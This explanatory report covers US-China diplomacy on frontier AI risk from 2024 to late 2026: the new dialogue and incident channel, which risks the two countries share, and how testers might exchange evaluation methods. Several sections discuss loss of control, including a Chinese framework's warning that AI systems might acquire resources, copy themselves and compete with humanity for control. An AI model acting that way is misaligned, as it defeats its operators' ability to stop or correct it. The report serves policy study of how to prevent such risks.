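# US-China cooperation on frontier AI risk: technical exchanges and binding treaties

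## What the two governments have agreed, and the terms of the question

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their governments first held talks on the risks of AI in May 2024 and did not resume them until 2026. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI and a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither measure limits what either country may build or use. Some people hope that such modest contacts will eventually make a binding agreement possible. Others doubt that the two countries will ever sign a treaty, or that they should.

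The Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since September 2026. American officials therefore write SI to mean what nearly everyone else calls AI.

### Forms of cooperation, in order of commitment

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks include only government officials, Track 2 talks include only private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. Track 2 talks involve the least commitment because professors, company researchers and retired officials cannot make promises for a government.

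A technical exchange is regular contact between specialists who share methods and findings on AI risk without bargaining over limits. Either private experts or governments can run one. In a government exchange, official testers might compare how each side checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Each government spends some staff time and discloses a little of what it knows.

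An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government quickly tells the other about a serious AI incident. A government that uses it admits to a rival that something has gone wrong, perhaps at one of its own leading companies. The channel is a confidence-building measure, which is a step that makes intentions or activities easier for others to understand without limiting capabilities.

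A political commitment is a public promise between governments about how they will act. A government that breaks it loses credibility but violates no duty under international law. A binding treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. Arms control treaties often come with verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps the agreement.

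This order ranks how firmly governments bind themselves, not how much safety they gain. Two states can sign a treaty so vague that it changes nothing, while a phone call over an incident channel could head off a war. Governments can also become safer through parallel action, which falls outside this order. Each side adopts a safety measure for its own reasons, without making it conditional on the other. If Washington and Beijing each required safety tests before a model's release because each feared its own companies' models, both would benefit without an agreement.

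Low-commitment contact may or may not lead to stronger commitments. The case for starting with it is that it builds trust. Trust here means how likely one side thinks the other is to keep to restraint if the first side does. Contact could raise that estimate, leave it unchanged, or lower it if one side comes away convinced that the other is racing.

Technical exchanges may not lead to a binding treaty. In aisafetychina's survey of Chinese experts, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic". She prefers narrow work where interests overlap, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly told the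 news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If they are right, these more limited forms of cooperation have to be judged by their direct effects. Someone who puts a high probability on loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct, may answer that only enforceable limits would address the danger, and that talks and hotlines do not.

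### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina says the Geneva talks led to this agreement. The timing is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence, since leaders can agree on such a statement without a technical dialogue. aisafetychina also says the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

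China's foreign ministry announced that President Donald Trump and Xi had a "constructive exchange" on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and that they agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue. It gave no details of the dialogue's scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. He described a narrow aim of stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had talked of checking the brakes before setting off, which could cover much more than keeping models from non-state actors.

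The leaders also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and Xi was still using nearly the same phrase in November. Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

### The first session, inside the trade talks

The two sides met in New York on Sunday 20 September for the eighth round of their trade consultations. He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade with the United States, led one delegation. Bessent led the other, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the state news agency's report, covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days after the meeting, a Commerce Ministry spokesman described it as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US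 economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

At the meeting, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls (US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips) out of the discussion, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

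Putting AI under the trade talks helps because those talks are held often and have both leaders' attention. It also exposes the AI dialogue to disputes that have nothing to do with AI. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the trade consultations broke down, the AI dialogue would lose its venue and quite possibly the two men who lead it.

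### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. By the end of it, the two governments had agreed on the alert system that Bessent had floated on the Sunday, the dialogue itself, and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

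The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit shortly before midnight on 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese government published its own account on the 26th. In the table, the US government's wording comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese government's comes from The Straits Times.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
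|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Stated purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

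The two accounts match in substance, but the White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Chinese officials have continued to call it AI, so either the agreement on terms was looser than the White House suggested or Beijing does not consider itself bound by it. The dates also differ slightly. The White House's "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording specified November.

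In both versions, the stated purpose is only to exchange views on AI's benefits and risks. The quoted wording does not mention limits on AI, negotiation or verification. In the order above, the September outcome counts as a political commitment to create two less demanding things, a dialogue and an incident channel. It left the channel almost undefined. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using it or what a notification would contain.

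Haste probably explains part of this, since Bessent made his proposal only five days before the announcement. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations who said that time had been very short and that the two countries would discuss specifics in November. The commentary proposes an agenda for that session. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents must be reported, how quickly, and what the consequences of not reporting them would be. Finally, they would make AI part of wider US-China exchanges and let other countries be heard. This agenda is not an official Chinese position, but it is more demanding than the September texts.

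### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American statement of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York. He spoke on 10 November 2026 at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private body that promotes ties between the two countries (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik quotes the speech directly in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and AFP independently quoted one of the same passages.

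Bessent said that Trump had directed him to establish the dialogue, and that it should protect both countries from the technology's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. Either side would use the direct channel to promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The two sides would also exchange best practices on testing advanced models before companies release them and on keeping people "firmly in command" of what the technology does. Bessent wanted the two countries to show that competition and responsible leadership can go together. He also said that the US would prioritize superintelligence in its talks with China at the coming APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

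This goes well beyond the aim he gave in May. Two governments can work to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals without revealing much about their own systems, but to compare tests of advanced models before release, they have to discuss the models their own companies are building. If the exchange happens as he described, it would be a technical exchange between governments as defined above. He did not mention limits on AI development in the reported passages.

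A week later, in mid-November, Reuters' sources said that the channel was still not operational and that the two governments had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, three days after Washington issued a new rule on remote access to advanced chips. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Xinhua account carried by Global Times (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government put this in a written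 statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference but does not list them.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as the 27th and said the two teams were working out the agenda and list of participants online and in person, as part of the trade consultations. It is the only report that names a day. Its details deserve some caution, because it says the two sides agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, while both governments had specified November. News searches in English and Chinese up to early December found no report that the session took place or of who attended.

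Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the two governments' new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the following day. Because that meeting was made public, the lack of any announcement about an AI session in the same week is some evidence that the session did not go ahead on schedule. Officials may still have met without announcing it, or may have decided that the conversation in Shenzhen was the November exchange.

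The next fixed date is the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and that the two would meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). No report so far mentions AI as a planned topic for that meeting.

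## Which frontier AI risks the two countries share

In September the two governments promised to exchange views on AI's risks, but they did not specify which ones. The choice matters because they can reduce some risks without trading concessions, while others are part of their rivalry.

In this section, a risk is shared if each state would want the other to reduce it even with no other benefit to itself. For example, if Chinese engineers stopped their models from helping terrorists make nerve agents, Americans would be safer even if Washington won no concession and China's AI industry did not slow down. The definition sets aside other benefits because a rival's restraint usually brings a competitive advantage too. Washington might be pleased if Chinese companies stopped training new models, even if it did not fear those models.

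A danger that one state deliberately poses to the other is not shared in this sense. The United States would like China to stop hacking American infrastructure, but a government that orders such hacking finds it useful and would expect something in return for stopping. The two sides have to bargain over such threats, whereas they can often reduce a shared risk through parallel action.

Governments can also use the same words for different dangers, so agreeing on a list of risks is only a first step. China Media Project argues in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

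### The two official documents

China's fullest official account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversees the two bodies that issued it, a standards committee known as TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework and stress that it is not binding.

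The US counterpart is Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. Trump told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not mention biological weapons or AI escaping human control.

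That silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the order is a narrow set of instructions rather than a broad catalogue of risks like Framework 2.0. Trump also issued a memorandum on AI security in June. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) reads the order and memorandum together as covering military applications and malicious use as well as cybersecurity.

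### Terrorists and criminals

The two countries' interests match most clearly on preventing non-state actors from making biological and chemical weapons. Framework 2.0 warns that models learn the underlying science from their training data and that terrorists could use it to design and make such weapons, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. The framework calls on developers to keep such sensitive material out of the training data.

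The US government has acted on related fears, though the June order omits them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that American nuclear security officials and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. It describes weapons misuse as perhaps the most tractable early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to gain weapons knowledge. A pathogen released in one country could also spread to the other.

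The two sides may still disagree about the remedy. Nearly all of China's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them, including by removing their safeguards. Framework 2.0 concedes that such models make it easier for criminals to build malicious ones, but it proposes little beyond better assessment of security flaws. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) predicts that Beijing will see any American pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back China's industry.

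Cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists are less clearly a shared risk. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and Framework 2.0 also covers AI misuse in cyberspace. Each country would be better off if the other's models were useless to criminals. But a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and each government suspects the other of carrying out attacks.

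In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and it let selected organisations use the model to fix their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In July the US government was still restricting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Americans would have some reason to share the tool if their main concern were protecting Chinese systems from criminals, but they seem to worry more about what the Chinese state would do with it.

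### Loss of control

Chinese official documents now describe loss of control more starkly than American ones do. Framework 2.0 does not rule out sudden leaps in AI's intelligence, after which systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humanity for control. It suggests circuit breakers for extreme situations. Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" in a July 2026 speech, quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety organisation MIRI. The closest American equivalent is Bessent's November remark about keeping people "firmly in command". But both governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024).

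It is less clear that the two countries mean the same thing by "loss of control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025) found no established Chinese definition of the term. It proposes that control is lost when either the system fails to pursue the goals people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. By that definition, a faulty program that anyone could switch off would count. Framework 2.0 also uses the phrase for terrorists getting hold of weapons knowledge, which is a problem of misuse. A Chinese and an American official could therefore agree that loss of control is urgent while thinking of quite different events.

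The risk passes the test in the narrower sense of a system that defies its operators and that they cannot reliably stop. No government gains from an AI that nobody controls, wherever its developers live. Beijing has a further reason to worry, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The think tank believes Chinese leaders probably fear a rushed American model more than anything their own companies might build. That is a guess, but a plausible one. It also suggests that the US might want to publish its research on controlling AI even if China published nothing in return, since safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too.

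However, the strength of this shared interest depends on how seriously each government takes the danger. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely will not care much whether the other prevents it.

### Military decisions and state hacking

The two countries share some of the risk from AI in military and nuclear decisions. Xiao describes how a government could mistake a false warning or an unintended cyber action for a deliberate attack, and might retaliate if it had little trust and little time. Each state therefore has reason to want the other's systems to be reliable and under human command. The 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons is consistent with this interest. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's.

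The rest of the military risk comes from deliberate choices. Each side wants AI to make its forces more effective against the other, and would not give that up just because it frightens its rival. The two main documents do little to address this. Framework 2.0 says humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, but it refers to AI systems in general. Trump's June order requires the military to improve its cyber defences but sets no rule for AI in weapons or command.

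State cyber operations fail the test. Trump's order refers to "theft by adversaries", and Asia Society says that recent revelations of Chinese operations against American critical infrastructure have made the subject sensitive. China is suspicious too. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The NSA's director, who judges which American models are dangerous enough to count as covered, also commands US Cyber Command and so has a professional interest in using them.

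Xiao suggests that the two governments agree on categories of infrastructure to protect and on voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Both could benefit, but each would give up options in exchange for the other's restraint, which requires more trust than sharing information on terrorism.

### What 44 policy documents show

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of the two countries' positions in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They left out international declarations to focus on what each side tells its domestic audience. Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts line by line and sorted 430 quotations by risk and by method of governance. Two authors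 then separately graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not formally measure how consistently different readers sorted the quotations.

Researchers found strong overlap between the US and China on two risks: unreliable systems, and users not knowing enough about the AI they deal with. Overlap was moderate on five other categories, including weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. On governance, the two countries agreed most on using AI itself to improve safety and on consulting a wide range of stakeholders.

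The topics with the strongest grades matter least to the shared-risk test. Washington and Beijing may both want reliable chatbots at home without caring much about the other's, which makes their problems similar but not shared. The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities averages very different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but far more discussion of AI evading human control in the American documents than in the Chinese ones.

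The two countries differed even on weapons. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard, then removed the reference in a later draft. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classified them as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. American officials, by contrast, were asking whether a model made a weapon easier to build than the internet alone did.

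These findings reflect the situation in early 2024. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. China has since published Framework 2.0, which discusses weapons and loss of control at length. In a comparison of only the two governments' latest main documents, China would probably appear more worried than the US about losing control of AI.

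### Whether the concern is a priority

A government can list a risk without being willing to do much about it. The desire to control politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect that to change. They judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in what it says and does. TC260 took only four months to draft a plan for turning the first version of the framework into technical standards, but the standards that Sheehan and Singer mention as in force by October 2025 cover labels on AI-generated content, not weapons or control.

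The same objection applies to Washington. Trump began his June order by refusing to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation, and he made pre-release access voluntary. In September Bessent said the United States could not pause AI development because China would not.

The 2024 talks in Geneva suffered from this kind of mismatch. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. He thinks Chinese concern has since become more serious. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Sheehan and Singer note that Chinese officials launched Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than the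 United Nations, which suggests they wrote it mainly for Chinese regulators and developers.

This is decent evidence that the concern is real, but it does not show how much either government would sacrifice for it. A modest shared interest may be enough for comparing test methods, which requires little sacrifice, but holding back a valuable model requires far more. Washington came close to doing that in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models and the company withdrew one from public use. But it was trying to keep the models out of foreign hands, which also helps the United States compete.

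### Which risk to discuss first

Just before the first session in September, the Center for American Progress argued that loss of control should top the agenda. It warned that models may soon exceed people's ability to understand and control them, and cited the summer's incidents with AI agents as evidence. It said safety researchers need time most, but competition within and between the two countries keeps reducing the time they have. In its view, Washington and Beijing could work together to give researchers more time, even without trusting each other, if both understood how bad the outcome could be. It therefore recommended that the two sides begin to discuss "pacing the frontier", or moderating the speed of AI development.

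The think tank proposed starting with a definition of a "genuine security threat". It took the phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted to separate such threats from mere technological competition.

Xiao sees misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, beginning with cyber and biological risks, and malfunctions of advanced models as a second area. Asia Society also expects talks to begin with cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to reach loss of control only in the most optimistic case, because the people in both capitals who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with authority. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome an exchange on techniques for controlling models, but reject any negotiation over limits.

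Much of this disagreement is about the pace of development rather than loss of control. Slowing development affects who wins the race, so discussing it raises the suspicions the two governments already have. Agreeing on what loss of control means, or comparing ways to detect it, does not require either country to slow down. Xiao and Asia Society, on the other side of the dispute, probably underrate how hard it will be to discuss cyber risks, because both states use the same capabilities against each other.

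Biological misuse looks like the best first subject for talks, since the two countries' interests match and neither government has to defend its own conduct. They should start working on a definition of loss of control at the same time. If the Center for American Progress is even roughly right about the pace of AI, the two governments cannot wait for the easier talks to succeed first.

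## Technical exchanges: who talks, about what, and what stays secret

Even if Washington and Beijing agree to start with biological misuse, they still have to decide who will discuss it and what those people may tell each other. Bessent promised an exchange on testing in his November speech, but by early December neither government had announced how it would work.

### The steps of an exchange

The two sides first choose a problem narrow enough for specialists to work on. "AI safety" is too broad, but two teams can compare their procedures for testing whether a model helps a beginner make a pathogen. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, recommends starting with a working group on one or two subjects. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, likewise conclude from past US-China dialogues that such talks can last when they are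 regular and narrow in scope and both governments see some value in them.

Each government then names counterparts who do comparable work, because a diplomat who hears a tester explain a method is unlikely to spot its flaws.

Before the teams meet, each government decides what its people may disclose. Singer would bar both sides from explaining how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data, and from sharing the specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that developers feed into models. He wants American officials to prepare with the AI companies, which know best what would reveal a trade secret, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

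At the meeting, the teams compare methods. They might discuss how to organise a red team, which deliberately tries to make a model misbehave so its developer can fix the flaws before release. Singer thinks these conversations are useful because both countries' tests are still immature and mostly unstandardised.

Finally, the specialists report to someone who can act on what they learned, such as a regulator who can change a testing rule. Otherwise, the exchange may do no more than improve a few people's understanding.

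### The case for an exchange without bargaining

In their July commentary for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the official dialogue should consist of this kind of exchange rather than negotiation. They assume that both governments recognise certain risks as technical problems: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would benefit from better ways to find and reduce those risks whatever the other does, so neither needs to offer a concession, and export controls can stay in a separate forum.

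MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce it. They accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the dialogue after a long period of building confidence. But they also say the two governments should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms", so it is unclear what purpose those later talks would serve.

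The idea of parallel action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls it "AI safety in parallel" and expects the most important decisions to be domestic. He opposes offering China looser chip export controls in exchange for work on AI safety, because making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort and a government that does it only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want nothing except looser controls, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

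Sheehan argues that the two sides need to talk even if each is acting for its own reasons, because they can learn from each other. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while Chinese regulators have four years' experience of making companies register and test models. Officials who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will also assume that it has none. He does not expect them to take each other's word, but he thinks a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has seriously worked on a problem.

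A more serious problem is that parallel action excludes measures worth taking only if both sides take them. A government that delays its best model for six months loses ground if its rival does not, so it may refuse to act alone even if it would accept a joint delay. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus.

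Kimmel also describes a hawkish objection that Beijing has reason to concede very little and drag out talks. This is a stronger argument against negotiations than against exchanges. A government that is bargaining may hold back its own safety measures to trade later, but it has no reason to wait under parallel action.

### Triolo's wider arrangement

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and honorary fellow at Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, has a more ambitious proposal for the dialogue. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he thinks the talks could produce a way of managing crises, built on red lines that Washington and Beijing would draw together. These would cover biosecurity, cyber operations that use AI, stolen models, non-state actors' use of models, and military AI that escalates a conflict on its own.

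Asia Society, drawing on Triolo's work, expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years. Expert bodies would discuss how to evaluate models, national security and diplomatic institutions would provide political oversight, and the governments would add a few narrow confidence-building measures.

With such an arrangement, officials would know before an emergency what the other side considers intolerable. Comparing test methods does little to help a government quickly work out whether an attack on its power grid came from a runaway model or a foreign army. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that Triolo's plan goes beyond what anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

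They are probably right about most of his list. Red lines on cyber operations, military escalation and model theft would restrict what the two states do to each other, so the governments would have to bargain over them. But on biosecurity and non-state actors, specialists could agree on which model capabilities are alarming without either government giving up anything it wants to use.

### What happened in Geneva

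The May 2024 meeting was the first attempt at an official exchange, and analysts disagree about what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a mismatch in which Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Singer gives a similar account. Asia Society instead says that generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the channel, and that neither country had institutions with both the technical capacity and the authority to deal with frontier models.

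The delegation lists in Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* help reconcile these accounts. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the delegation, which fits the Brookings version. But four of the six Chinese bodies dealt mainly with domestic policy: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency. Sheehan believes that the American delegation came only from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

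Chhabra and Center both held technology posts, but in offices that make policy rather than test models. The American team could easily have been more technical than the diplomats who led the Chinese team and still have lacked professional model evaluators. Sheehan lists institutions, not individuals, so either team may have included a few testers.

The accounts of the Geneva meeting differ even on its subject. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military uses of AI, whereas Singer says the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks. The two governments seem never to have settled on a narrow problem or on matching counterparts. The meeting is therefore good evidence that those steps matter, but it is little evidence of whether American and Chinese testers could learn from each other.

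In the dialogue that began in September 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng have far more authority than the officials who led the Geneva talks, but they are finance and trade officials, not technical experts. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to pair senior officials with qualified technical experts from its main agencies.

### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that power over frontier models usually lies with people who cannot test them rather than with those who know most about testing. Xiao uses the same phrase and adds that much of the expertise is outside government, in companies and universities.

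In the United States, the most expert body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. Those agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block the release of a model that does badly. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluation reports. The National Security Agency has much more influence, but it also conducts cyber operations, which would make it an awkward partner for Chinese testers.

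China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions rather than a government agency. Sheehan traces its origin to 2024, when the Biden administration was preparing to host a new international network of AI safety institutes and foreign contacts told China that it could not be considered for an invitation without an institute of its own. Chinese agencies competed to control the new body, and the government eventually chose an association, which it launched in February 2025. Sheehan has heard that it comes under the NDRC.

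CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including Shanghai AI Lab. Its influential backers include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its influence over companies is less certain. Chinese developers renewed voluntary safety commitments under its name in 2025, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known AI companies, was not among them.

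Sheehan suggests that the Americans talk to the Cyberspace Administration of China about mandatory testing, since it already makes developers register and test their models. Most of these tests have been for politically unwelcome content, but a new working group at the regulator's standards body, TC260, now handles AI safety. Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs the party commission above the regulator, so the regulator's findings could quickly reach China's top leaders. However, the regulator has rarely discussed technical questions with foreign officials. An exchange might work best if CAISI's testers met both people from TC260, who write the rules, and people from Shanghai AI Lab, who run tests.

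The gap is a bigger obstacle to Triolo's plan than to the Brookings one, because Triolo's depends on agreeing on red lines, and nobody can do that without the authority to enforce them at home. The two testers in the Brookings plan can compare methods without that authority, provided that someone more powerful reads their report.

### What each topic gives away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 colleagues (2025), examines the risks of cooperating in four areas of research. For each area, the researchers asked whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

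| Area | Example | What cooperation could give away | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Details of chips and data-centre security | Lower |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Little, if the protocol only records what both sides know | Lower |
| Shared infrastructure | Building a joint computing cluster | Details of national systems, and computing power that a partner could misuse | Higher |
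| Evaluations | Testing a model's skill at cyberattacks | Secret knowledge of the field, and ways to get more out of a model | Higher |

Bucknall and colleagues based the ratings on their own reasoning, not an experiment, and rated only the risks of cooperation. They did not try to compare the benefits, so a low rating does not mean that a subject is worth cooperating on.

The topics Bessent wants to discuss fall mainly under evaluations, one of the harder areas. Testers often try to find the most a model can do, and their techniques can also improve its performance in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and has since been built into some developers' products. Anyone trying to build a dangerous skill into a model can also use a precise test of that skill to measure how close they are.

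The researchers suggest that rivals could avoid these problems by testing models for less sensitive risks, such as false or biased content. That would be safer, but it would leave out the weapons risks that give the two governments the best reason to talk. A better compromise is for the two sides to discuss protocols for sound testing but keep the dangerous contents of their tests secret. Sheehan similarly suggests moving to broader approaches if the technical details prove too risky.

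He also offers a rule for deciding what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale, and some techniques greatly improve both. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. Officials would have to judge such cases one by one.

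### An example: testing for biological misuse

An American team and a Chinese team that want to compare how they test for biological misuse first have to agree on what to measure. If one team counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a model that refuses 95 out of 100 looks fairly safe. The same model may look dangerous to a team that measures how much it helps someone who keeps trying, because one of the five remaining answers could be the one that person needs.

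The teams might choose to measure uplift, which is how much better beginners do with the model than with the internet alone. Each team may then explain how it recruits beginners, how long it gives them and how experts mark the results. It keeps secret the dangerous questions and their answers, the biology data its developers used, its best prompts, and the model.

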